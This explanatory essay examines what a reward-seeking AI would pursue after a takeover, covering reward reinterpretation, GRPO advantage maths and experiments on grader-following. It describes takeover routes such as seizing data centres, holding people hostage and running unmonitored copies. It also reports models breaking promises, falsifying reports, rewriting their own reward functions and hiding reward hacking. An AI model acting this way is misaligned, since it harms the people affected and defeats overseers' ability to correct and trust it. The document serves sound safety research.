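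Other motives matter more to an AI that weighs reward by the probability that it is in training. Let P be that probability, and suppose the AI is again 90% motivated by reward and 10% by honesty. Cheating to get full reward is worth 0.9 × P, and honesty is worth 0.1. The AI cheats only if P is above 1/9, or about 11%. After a successful takeover, P would probably be well below this, so the AI would act on its other motives.

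*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that current models show a similar difference. Its author uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day and finds that it doesn't cheat in ordinary work, although it cheated so often in an evaluation that the testers couldn't give it a meaningful score. A commenter replies that models often cheat in everyday coding too. Neither observation shows what a model would do if it knew nobody would ever grade it again.

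An AI in control of its developers' computers could start its own training run, write a grader that always returned 1.0, and receive the reward for completing a trivial task. One short episode would take very little computing power. If the AI wanted a higher return, it could design an endless episode with a reward at every step.

It's unclear why an AI that wanted a high return on its current episode would build a new training process after takeover, because it would have no current episode to improve. A chess player who wants to win the game she is playing doesn't necessarily want to start another when it ends. An AI would build a new training process only if it wanted there to be episodes with high returns. It would also have to accept a process it had designed itself as a genuine source of reward, much as an AI that wants a full counter has to decide whether newly built counters qualify.

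The AI might need a training process anyway to keep its copies working for it. In a footnote, Mallen points out that a reward-seeker that secretly launches an unmonitored copy of itself may have trouble controlling the copy. The copy would know that nobody was training it, so it might see no reason to help. It could still cooperate out of habit, or the original could find a way to motivate it. After a takeover, an AI that relied on thousands of copies could motivate them with reward, which would require running graders and defining episodes for them.

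The AI could also decide that "reward" had always meant something else, such as what its old graders would have thought of its work, the number in a register, or the total reward of all future runs. If it chose the graders' opinion, it would have a reason to keep doing its old tasks well. It could easily reach the largest number a fixed-size register can hold, but a total over all future runs would have no maximum.

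All three reinterpretations fit an AI that got high rewards throughout training, so its training may not determine which one it chooses. Mallen expects an intelligent AI in this position to notice that its choice of goal could decide what happens to the world. This could prompt it to think carefully about what it wants, with unpredictable results.

### Whether the goal would last

A desire for reward might not survive this kind of reflection. A weak long-term goal could win out, and Mallen also points out that concepts such as reward and return fit many situations poorly. He asks what an AI would make of having full control of the reward process, "or of the stars". As the AI considers a wider range of actions, it may find these concepts less useful for choosing between them.

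A long-term goal might need to arise in only one run to spread to others. Redwood Research points out that most such goals give an AI a reason to recruit others, which it could do through memory files, shared code or messages. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of forming a long-term goal, the chance that at least one of ten million independent runs forms one is over 99.99%. The other runs might then adopt that goal, though how easily goals spread this way is uncertain.

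Mallen also argues that secret reasoning would tend to push an AI towards opposing its developers. The AI would already have broken their rules to get the computing power for this reasoning, and would have to keep hiding this or admit it. He therefore doubts that an AI would still be a reward-seeker by the time it could take over. If he is right, the AI's behaviour after takeover would depend on whatever goal had replaced its desire for reward.

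Continued training could make the goal more stable by giving the AI a clear notion of reward to seek, so that it had less reason to question what it wanted. Training would also penalise behaviour that lowered the AI's score. Mallen expects this to reduce the spread of long-term goals somewhat, although an AI could still pursue such a goal while scoring well.

This protection would probably disappear once the AI controlled its own grader. If it gave every attempt 1.0, the average would be 1.0 and every advantage would be zero. The updates would no longer favour any behaviour over another, so training would stop reinforcing the old goal and would not correct a new one. If the weights stopped changing, though, each new run would begin with the same dispositions as the last. A goal that one run adopted through reflection would be lost unless that run passed it on to later runs.

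The AI might also deliberately protect its goal. Halfway through an episode, an AI that wants a high return has a reason to avoid changes that would make it stop pursuing that return, but no such reason to care what it will want in the next episode. If episodes lasted an hour, its desire for reward could therefore drift from one episode to the next. An AI that treated its entire time in power as one endless episode would have a reason to preserve that desire indefinitely. Its undiscounted return would also have no maximum.

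## Which referent training would produce, in theory

An AI would protect a desire for reward only if training had given it one. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would do that. Even researchers who expect this outcome have said much less about which form of reward the AI would want.

### Whether reward becomes a goal at all

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner uses the example of a person eating pizza. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". These thoughts are about friends, food and shops, so the person comes to care more about those things. Reward would strengthen a desire for reward only if the person had already been eating for the sake of reward.

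Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because the button never strengthened any thoughts about pressing it. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press the button instead of picking up rubbish.

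Training selects for models that get high reward, but Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything, which would soon destroy a real agent.

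Turner asks why a robot working in a blue room would think about reward any more than about the blue walls. One possible answer, from Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, is that thinking about reward can raise a model's score. Her imaginary model, Alex, knows that it is in training and that its human graders have false beliefs and blind spots. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding its discovery that the Earth orbits the Sun.

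Suppose a model thinks about its grader in one attempt out of ten. If those attempts score 0.8 on average and the others score 0.7, the overall average is 0.71. The attempts that involve thinking about the grader then have an average advantage of +0.09 and the others −0.01, so training makes the model think about its grader more often. If both kinds of attempt average 0.7, training favours neither. The dispute therefore depends on whether thoughts about reward occur during training, which is a question for experiment, and on whether they raise the score when they do.

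Turner's robot never thinks about reward while it works. A language model has read about reinforcement learning before it is trained that way, so it can think about reward from the start. Turner says he hasn't tried to analyse this case. He added in a 2023 note that the essay addresses methods that directly reinforce a model's actions, without planning over a model of the world.

Cotra's *Appendices* argue that varied tasks make thinking about reward more useful. A model that faces only a few kinds of task can memorise what works for each, but if it often meets tricky new situations, it will probably score better by working out how to get the most reward. Turner concedes that many different tasks could all reinforce the same thoughts about reward, but says they would reinforce the rewarded activities just as strongly.

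In Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen argues that reward is a simple goal because it applies to every task. An AI that sought reward only to gain power later would need an extra reasoning step to check whether reward was still the best route to power. If that check never changed what the AI did in training, the check might gradually disappear, leaving an AI that just wanted reward.

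*Scheming AIs* gives more weight to the possibility that an AI would seek reward as a means to something else, because a huge variety of long-term goals could lead it to do so, while only a few goals amount to wanting reward itself. Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25% chance that a model would perform well in training largely as a means to power, assuming that it pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. Cotra doesn't claim that Alex would want reward for its own sake. She argues that many different underlying goals produce the same behaviour once a model is trying to get a high score. These arguments are therefore stronger evidence that training would produce reward-seeking behaviour than that it would make reward a final goal.

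### What training can tell apart

Carlsmith argues that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ unwanted goals for every wanted one, a hundred updates that each eliminated half of the remaining unwanted goals could overcome those odds. But an update can eliminate an unwanted goal only if that goal leads to a different score than the wanted one. Developers can train away curiosity, for instance, by putting the model in situations where following its curiosity scores badly. They would find it much harder to separate a desire for the grader's verdict from a desire for the stored number, because the verdict and the number almost always match.

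Cotra's *Appendices* describe an agent that learned to collect gems in a maze where every gem was yellow, so its training never separated being a gem from being yellow. When it later had to choose between a gem of another colour and a different yellow object, it went for the yellow object. The different forms of reward also usually occur together in training, but developers sometimes separate them, often without meaning to.

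A bug might send 1.0 to the training update while the log records 0.7. If this happened often, training would favour a desire for the number used in the update. But developers read the logs when they decide which version of a model to keep, so their choices would favour an AI that kept the logged number high. Both claims are inferences, and such bugs may be too rare for either effect to matter.

Changes of grader are more common. If developers replace their 2023 grader in 2024, a model that still tries to score well with the old one will lose points, so Carlsmith expects training to favour a desire for high scores from whatever process is currently in use.

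Developers may also train on only some of the episodes they record. A model could want the reward it actually receives, or the reward it would receive if developers chose its episode for training. If it wants actual reward, it might spend effort getting its episode chosen, and training would penalise that effort whenever it lowered the score. Training might therefore favour wanting the reward an episode would get if someone scored it. An AI that wants this might have no reason to run a training process after a takeover, though Carlsmith doesn't discuss this.

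### Why the size of a reward can disappear

Training might also fail to teach a model how much more a large reward is worth than a small one. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a widely used method in which a model attempts the same task several times. If attempt i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how far rewards typically lie from the average. Four attempts with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the rewards are instead 0, 0, 1000 and 1000, the average and standard deviation are both 500, so the advantages are the same.

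The same thing happens with any group. If developers multiply every reward by a positive number a and then add b, the average becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ. The new advantage is

(arᵢ + b − aμ − b) / aσ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

The model gets the same update as before. Software usually adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes almost no difference unless the rewards are nearly equal.

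This still applies when one reward is enormous. If one attempt out of n gets a positive reward and the rest get 0, its advantage is √(n − 1), however large the reward is, and no other combination of rewards can give an attempt in that group a larger advantage. In a group of eight, the advantage is about 2.65 whether the reward is 1 or a trillion.

Dividing by σ also enlarges small differences. In a group of two, it keeps only the sign of the difference, so rewards of 0.70 and 0.69 become +1 and −1 (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small extra reward based on their own predictions. When every attempt in a group failed at the main task, dividing by σ cancelled out the extra reward's weight, so a tiny signal could produce a full-sized update.

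The advantage depends more on how unusual a success is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the example of eight attempts split seven to one. If only one passes, its advantage is 2.65. If seven pass, each has an advantage of only 0.38, though the reward for passing is 1 in both cases.

Some methods leave out the division. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") only subtracts the average reward, so rewards of 0, 0, 1000 and 1000 give advantages of −500, −500, 500 and 500. RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this gives the same advantages as Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor. Many methods also use clipping, which limits how far one round of updates pushes the probability of an action.

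| Method | Divides by the standard deviation | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes, within each group | Yes |
| PPO, an older method | Usually, across a whole batch | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO | No | Yes |
| RLOO, in its basic form | No | No |

Even without the division, multiplying every reward by 1,000 would make little difference in the long run if training used Adam, a common rule for applying updates that divides each one by the typical size of recent updates. But if one task gave a reward of 1,000 and all the others gave 1, that task would dominate training under Dr. GRPO.

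### Whether training teaches a taste for huge rewards

These details could affect how an AI weighs a large reward against a likely one. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Four take a guaranteed reward of 1, and four take a gamble with a 1% chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 10 on average. But in 96% of such groups no gamble pays off, so GRPO gives the cautious attempts an advantage of +1 and the gambles −1.

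In nearly all the remaining groups, one gamble succeeds. It gets an advantage of 2.65, while the other seven attempts get about −0.38 each. The winner's advantage is far too small to make up for the groups without a winner, so on average GRPO trains the model to take the guaranteed reward. Dr. GRPO keeps the full size of each win, so it trains the model to gamble.

GRPO favours caution in this example only when the group is small. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that as groups get larger, the direction of GRPO's updates approaches that of ordinary updates towards higher expected reward. With 800 attempts split evenly between the two options, GRPO would also favour the gamble. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also reports that when outcomes are random, models trained to make predictions with standard GRPO became overconfident, while models trained without the division stayed well calibrated.

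Clipping could have an effect similar to that of small groups. Suppose an action has a probability of 10% and clipping limits the relative increase to 20%. Once the probability reaches 12%, the software doesn't raise it further until after collecting new attempts. An AI that gave up likely rewards for a small chance of an enormous one would therefore lose reinforcement when it failed and gain no more than usual when it succeeded.

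This is why Mallen suggests that clipping might favour an AI that values return only up to a bound, or instead one that aims directly at influencing its own future behaviour, because reinforcement gives it that influence. Either effect requires training to include returns large enough to reach the limit. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, an AI that values return without limit and one that stops caring above 1 will make the same choices, so clipping can't favour either.

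GRPO may also encourage a model to seek near-certainty. Let p be a model's chance of passing a task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, Dr. GRPO pushes up p itself, while GRPO pushes up 2 arcsin √p. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the latter by about 0.137, while an equal rise from 50% to 50.9% increases it by only 0.018. A model could conceivably learn from this to put unusual effort into removing the last bit of risk, as Cohen's agent does when it defends its reward. But GRPO gives the same extra weight to tasks that the model almost always fails, and this weighting changes how much one task counts against another, so developers can't infer from it how the model would value certainty within a single task.

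### Numbers the model has never met

Language models usually don't see their numerical reward. The invoice model may learn how many tests its program passed, but the 0.7 isn't in the text it reads.

The model also never receives a reward above 1.0, so training can't have taught it what to do about a reward of 2.0. Models that want a pass, a reward of at least 1, or the largest possible number would all have scored equally well. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker can be wrong about what its graders reward, and that continued training typically reduces such errors. But more training of the same kind wouldn't separate these models, because their attitudes to rewards above the maximum never affect their scores.

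Cotra considers three things that Alex might mean by reward, and each leads to a different kind of takeover. If Alex wants a high number in a company's records, it could seize the data centre, edit the number and defend it. If it wants certain people to enter a high number, it could take those people hostage. If it wants people to believe that it is doing a good job, it could show them fake records or interfere with their brains. An AI that only wants the number in the records wouldn't need people, while the other two would need to keep at least some people alive. Cotra expects a takeover to serve the AI better than continued obedience under most interpretations of reward, but she doesn't say which interpretation training would produce.

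### How the training set-up could matter

Pass-or-fail tests teach a model that passing is better than failing. The simplest description is that it has learned to get good verdicts, and the best verdict is a pass on every test. This kind of training doesn't reward an interest in larger numbers.

When no test can score an answer, developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In the common Bradley–Terry design, if two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

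1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. Because only the difference matters, the scores have no natural zero or maximum. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved results with noisy scores of this kind, but made little difference with pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics. Without that division, an answer that beats the average by 4 points gets twice the advantage of one that beats it by 2.

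The model in training still doesn't see these scores. It can only learn what kind of answer earns a high one, so if it develops anything like a desire for reward, that will most likely be a desire for approval. It's unclear whether approval has a maximum. There is a limit to how pleased a person can be with one answer, but a reward model might give an even higher score to a strange input that no person would like.

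Some tasks have a score that the model can see and that has no upper limit, such as profit or the speed of a program. Cotra expects that once AIs work faster than people can follow, developers will increasingly rely on crude measures like whether profits are rising. They might also reward an AI for the money it earns each day or the efficiency of the chips it designs. A model trained this way would repeatedly learn that a higher figure is better than a lower one, and would never reach a figure where this stopped being true.

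This gives the best reason to expect the model to want reward without limit. Dividing by the standard deviation would still teach it that more is better, because the higher figure still gets the larger advantage. In small groups, though, the model might learn that more is always better without learning to take huge risks for much more. It might also come to want the money itself, in which case it wouldn't value a false figure in the accounts.

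Other agents learn to predict reward and then choose the plan with the highest prediction. AIXI works like this by definition, and Turner agrees that it would seize control of its reward, but he doesn't think real training produces anything like AIXI. In such an agent, the predictor would have to match the reward that arrived, so the agent would be more likely than a language model to want the signal or the return. If the predictor had seen only rewards from 0 to 1, its design would determine whether it could predict a 2. If it couldn't predict anything above 1, the agent would have no reason to build a larger register.

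| Set-up | What the scores teach | Referent it probably favours (inference) | Highest level (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail tests | Passing beats failing | The grader's good verdict | A pass on every test |
| Learned reward model | Some kinds of answer beat others | The grader's approval | Unclear |
| Visible score without a limit | A higher figure always beats a lower one | The numeric value, or the thing it measures | None |
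| Planning over predicted reward | Some plans lead to more reward | The signal or the return | The highest reward the predictor can represent |

Developers usually train a single model with several of these set-ups. The model might then learn a broad idea such as "doing well by whatever standard applies here", which would leave it without a clear aim once it set the standards itself.

### Simplicity and ideas from human writing

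When several goals would earn the same scores in training, the one a model ends up with depends on which a network learns most easily. "As much reward as possible" is a simpler idea than "reward up to 1.0", but "pass the test" is simpler than either, and none of them involves registers or number formats. Mallen counts an AI as a reward-seeker if it wants to perform well by the training criteria, and considers a desire for the literal reward variable only "somewhat plausible". Carlsmith thinks differences in simplicity may be too small to matter, especially if training leaves a model room to do less than its best.

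A model's idea of reward probably also comes from the text it was trained on before reinforcement learning. That text describes school marks, which stop at 100%, and high scores in games, which often have no limit. It also includes stories, such as Gwern's, about AIs that seize their own reward, and a model that came to see itself as a reward-seeker might take them as a guide. Nobody has worked out in theory which of these ideas would prevail.

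Mallen's account of selection suggests that strong selection would favour a desire for return or reinforcement if the advantage and the verdict often disagreed. Training changes the weights according to the advantage, and only indirectly according to the verdict, so when the two disagree, it reinforces an AI that aims at something closer to the weight change. Familiar ideas from human writing would instead favour a desire for approval or a good score, and they may matter more if disagreements are as rare as Carlsmith expects.

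### How far ahead an AI would want reward

The same uncertainty applies to how far ahead an AI looks. Training penalises a desire for later reward only when it lowers the AI's reward in the current episode. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and developers then score it in a separate episode on whether it admits this. An honest answer earns a reward of 1, but the model expects the developers to close the loophole in response, and the loophole is worth 0.3 on each of its next ten tasks. A model that wants only the current reward will confess. A model that adds up its future rewards will keep quiet to protect the 3 it expects from the loophole, and will get a low score.

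If no episode affects another, the two models will behave identically and training can't separate them. Thinking about later episodes would still take time that the model could have spent on its task, and Carlsmith expects this extra reasoning to count against AIs with long-term plans. He also points out that goals may not come with time limits by default, and that the time a model cares about might not match calendar time. People write about a model by name, as if all its copies were one continuing character, and a model that has read such text might begin training with an interest in the rewards of every copy.

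A model that looked even further ahead might confess after all, so that training wouldn't change its goals. Carlsmith doubts that this would fully protect them. He imagines someone who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. They might end up obsessed with bricks, or preferring very different charities. A desire for reward in this episode and a desire for reward in all episodes are also so similar that a small change to the weights could turn one into the other.

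Developers' checks may favour AIs that plan further ahead. Mallen describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training inside a sealed environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about the current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then not release it, but an AI that wants to influence how the released model behaves will refuse. Developers who keep rejecting or retraining the AIs that accept could end up with one that conceals what it wants.

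Carlsmith thinks models are more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode if they learn from long tasks, such as making as much money as possible for a company over the next year. Such a task also has a visible score with no upper limit. If a model came to want the score itself, and still wanted it after the year ended, it could use any amount of time and matter to raise the score.

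## Experiments on what trained models pursue

Two models with different goals can get identical scores throughout training. To tell them apart, researchers have to find a situation in which those goals lead to different actions. In most experiments so far, the model has to choose between what the grader rewards and what the user wants.

In one simple test, a user asks for an odd number, and an attached note shows that a grader will reward an even one. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, meaning a copy saved late in a stage of its training, ignored the user to satisfy the grader. Across a set of tests with similar conflicts by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints took the action that would satisfy the grader in about 40% of transcripts. But a capable model may recognise such a conflict as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 did this in one transcript and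 wrote its code in the user's preferred style, so someone who read only the code would have concluded that the model cared about users.

### Changing what a model believes

To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs before the test began. They described an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. A language model expanded the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and internal memos. They then continued training the tested model on these documents. The documents described the grader's preferences but no AI's behaviour, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

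Early attempts with one set of preferences failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that wanted to please users could similarly infer that users liked whatever the grader rewarded.

The researchers therefore gave the model two opposing preferences at once, and trained two copies of it. One copy learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks and users wanted single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the proportion of programs that mainly use double quotation marks, the measure is

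R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

The result is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and about zero if it ignores both. The experiment also covered two other style choices: how to build a list, and whether a program should handle errors or stop when they occur. Besides the wishes of the grader and users, the documents described an invented EU law and the wishes of OpenAI's leadership. The law served as a control because the researchers expected it to have little influence on coding.

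A rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, so the researchers also compared log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 90% counts the same as a rise from 90% to about 98.8%, because each multiplies the odds by nine.

To check the method, they made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one that favoured the grader, one that favoured users and one that favoured the leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for that party and kept the transcripts in which it did. They then rewrote the model's reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained a fresh copy on the edited transcripts. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. When the documents gave the grader and users different preferences about how to build a list, the version trained to favour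 the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points.

The version trained to favour users did less well. It still sided slightly with the grader on three other sets of tasks, though less than the original gpt-oss-120b had. Separate checks showed that the training had taken hold least well in this version. The researchers warn that a small amount of training on edited transcripts probably teaches surface habits, so the method might not work as well on deeper preferences.

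### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a stage of o3's training that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, regardless of which party opposed it. The gaps changed much less when the documents opposed users, the leadership and EU law to one another. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

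The rise was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller, and uncertain for some pairs, on programming exercises that the model solved with tools and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why. The model may have been less interested in its grader on those tasks or recalled the documents less often.

The researchers also used the promise task to measure how often the model made a promise and then broke it. In this task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use that tool. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The researchers ran about 300 attempts per condition.

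| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the odds of a broken promise roughly doubled for the early checkpoint and rose about 68-fold for the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership condemned broken commitments, reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and decided to make the promise and break it.

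The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader wanted a finished task. That belief therefore hardly changed its behaviour, and it may have held the belief already. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets discussed honesty at length. In a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap between the two sets was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

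### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research provided two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by changing the files that tested their code. If cheating makes a model care more about its grader in general, these models should also respond more strongly to documents about quotation marks and lists, even though those documents never mention cheating.

On short Python tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured how much beliefs about the grader changed the way each model built lists. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which gives the measurement some independent support.

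All these comparisons test whether a model follows the grader's wishes over those of users, developers and lawmakers. They don't show which form of reward the model might be pursuing, because a higher score from the grader would normally raise every form together.

The results look fairly stable. When the researchers repeated one experiment five times on a smaller model, the rate varied by 4 to 6 percentage points, far less than the 78-point difference for the late checkpoint. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the true variation is probably larger. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short, simple tasks.

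A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero on a new model could just mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. One party's documents might also be more convincing than another's. That could distort any one checkpoint's result but wouldn't explain why the gap grew, since all the checkpoints were trained on the same documents. More capable models might notice that someone had implanted a belief and hide how they would otherwise act on it.

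### Models that set their own reward

Researchers can let a model choose its own score instead of giving it beliefs about a grader. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports a 2025 experiment in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did simple arithmetic, judged whether film reviews were positive, and summarised news articles. Each model was trained under three conditions.

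| Condition | Does the model grade its own work? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score, whatever grade the model gives |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade, from 0 to 1 |

Comparing Honest with Selfgrade isolates the effect of control over reward, because the model grades itself in both. On summaries, the external score measured overlap with a reference summary. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1 in the Selfgrade condition, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

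Llama also overrated its summaries when its grades didn't affect its reward. Its average grade exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55 in the Honest condition and 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition, so control over reward accounts for the difference of 0.37. On arithmetic and film reviews, the Honest models barely inflated their grades. Models that inflated their grades didn't always stop doing the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic in the Selfgrade condition while still grading itself too highly.

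The study includes a short proof that a cap on reward doesn't remove the incentive to inflate. Let r be the most a model can expect from honest work in one round, and let γ again be the discount factor. If the model gives itself 1 in every round, its return is 1 / (1 − γ). If it works honestly for one round and gives itself 1 from then on, its return is at most r + γ / (1 − γ). The difference is

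1 / (1 − γ) − r − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − r

The model therefore gives up 1 − r in reward by working honestly for a round, whatever the discount factor. If honest work earns 0.2, it gives up 0.8.

Training could have produced the low accuracy by teaching Llama a habit of writing high grades, even if Llama doesn't want anything. Turner would expect reward to work this way. Nothing in the Selfgrade condition rewarded a better summary. Each update reinforced the summary and the grade together, so a poor summary that happened to come with a high grade became more likely too.

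The experiment separates the recorded score from the quality of the work, but it doesn't separate the other forms of reward from one another, because the grade the model chose was the grader's verdict, the number used in the training update and the whole reward for that round. The model also couldn't choose a grade above 1, so a model seeking a full score would have behaved the same as one seeking the largest possible number.

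*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a different kind of capped reward, a signal of how well an agent's own needs were met. The agents could refill this signal directly, and its total return had a provable maximum. In both tasks, agents trained with PPO ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked. A modest penalty for refilling the signal was enough to make them do the task. These agents settled for an easy reward when a better one was available, unlike agents in formal models, which are assumed to find their best plan.

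Larger models can also keep exploiting a flawed score after researchers try to prevent it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models of up to 14 billion parameters in grid games whose score only roughly matched what the designers wanted. The models still exploited the score when the researchers changed the prompts, let them see more of the game's history, or adjusted how training assigned credit to actions. These games separate the observed reward from the intended one, as the rocks and diamonds did in Everitt and colleagues' models.

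### Pleasing a reward model and rewriting a reward function

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used invented documents to teach a model what reward models prefer. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model then behaved in line with those preferences. It had also learned to hide its aim. *Split Personality Training* (2026) examined an open copy, based on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which other researchers had trained to exploit fictional biases in reward models and then trained not to confess. In a baseline test, the copy admitted to reward hacking 0% of the time. Outside reviewers couldn't detect the exploits from its answers alone because the biases were made up.

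A reward model is an automatic grader that is supposed to imitate human judgement, and this experiment distinguishes its scores from human approval. It also shows that researchers can't always find out what a model pursues by asking it. The model learned this aim through deliberate training, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training would produce it.

Carson Denison and colleagues had tested something closer to wireheading a year earlier, in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that offered more and more scope for gaming the score, then gave them a new task in which the models could change their own reward function. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, report that some models changed it without having been trained to do so. They did this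 in less than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining the models to stop gaming the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

Uuk and colleagues call this weak evidence that reward hacking could contribute to a loss of control. The training sequence was artificial, and ordinary training might never lead a model through similar steps. Their assessment covers models available up to mid-2025, so newer models could be more or less likely to do this.

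The experiment separates the original grader's honest verdict from the reward process's output, but it may not separate the signal, the counter, the return and the number, because a rewritten function could raise all four together. The value a model wrote might give a further clue, since a model that wanted a full score could stop at the usual maximum, while one that wanted a larger number could exceed it. Uuk and colleagues do not report these values.

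### Asking for more reward than the data contain

Language models don't usually see their reward as a number, but Decision Transformer, an agent built by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), takes one as an input. It learns from recorded games, and predicts which action would come next in a game that ended with a given return (total reward). To use it, someone asks for a return of, say, 100. If the agent earns 30, the software lowers the request to 70, and continues until the episode ends.

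Chen and colleagues asked an agent for about five times the highest return in its data in two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest. The agent had no examples of how to earn a return that high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training places no constraint on what such an agent does when the requested return is far above anything it has seen. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) also found, in a simple test, that the agent had limited ability to choose good actions missing from its data.

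Asking for a high return can lead to poor choices even when that return appears in the data. Suppose half the recorded players took a safe action that always earned 10, and the others took a gamble with a 1% chance of earning 100 and otherwise nothing. Every game with a return of 100 includes the gamble, so an agent asked for 100 will gamble each time and earn 1 on average. If asked for 10, it would take the safe action and earn 10. Neither action has ever led to a return of 1,000, so the data don't determine what the agent would do if asked for that much.

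This work separates the return someone requests from the return the agent can achieve. It gives little evidence about what the agent wants, because the request comes from outside and the agent would aim for a low score just as readily. But a language model that came to want reward would face a similar gap in its experience if it had only ever received rewards between 0 and 1 and could suddenly get 1,000.

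### An experiment that could separate the forms of reward

None of these experiments shows whether a model pursues a signal, a stored counter, a return or a number without a limit. Researchers could test this by offering a model several rewards that usually occur together but are separated in the test. Suppose a model has just finished a coding task and can choose one of three endings to the episode.

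| Offer | Highest single reward | Total for the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Capped reward: one reward of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger number: one reward of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Longer episode: ten rewards of 1 | 1 | 10 |

A model that wanted the largest number would choose the reward of 5, while one that wanted the highest return would choose the longer episode unless it discounted later rewards too steeply. The ten rewards are worth about 9.6 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 4.5 with a factor of 0.8, which is less than the single reward of 5. Researchers could estimate how much the model discounts by varying the size of the single reward to find the point at which its choice switched.

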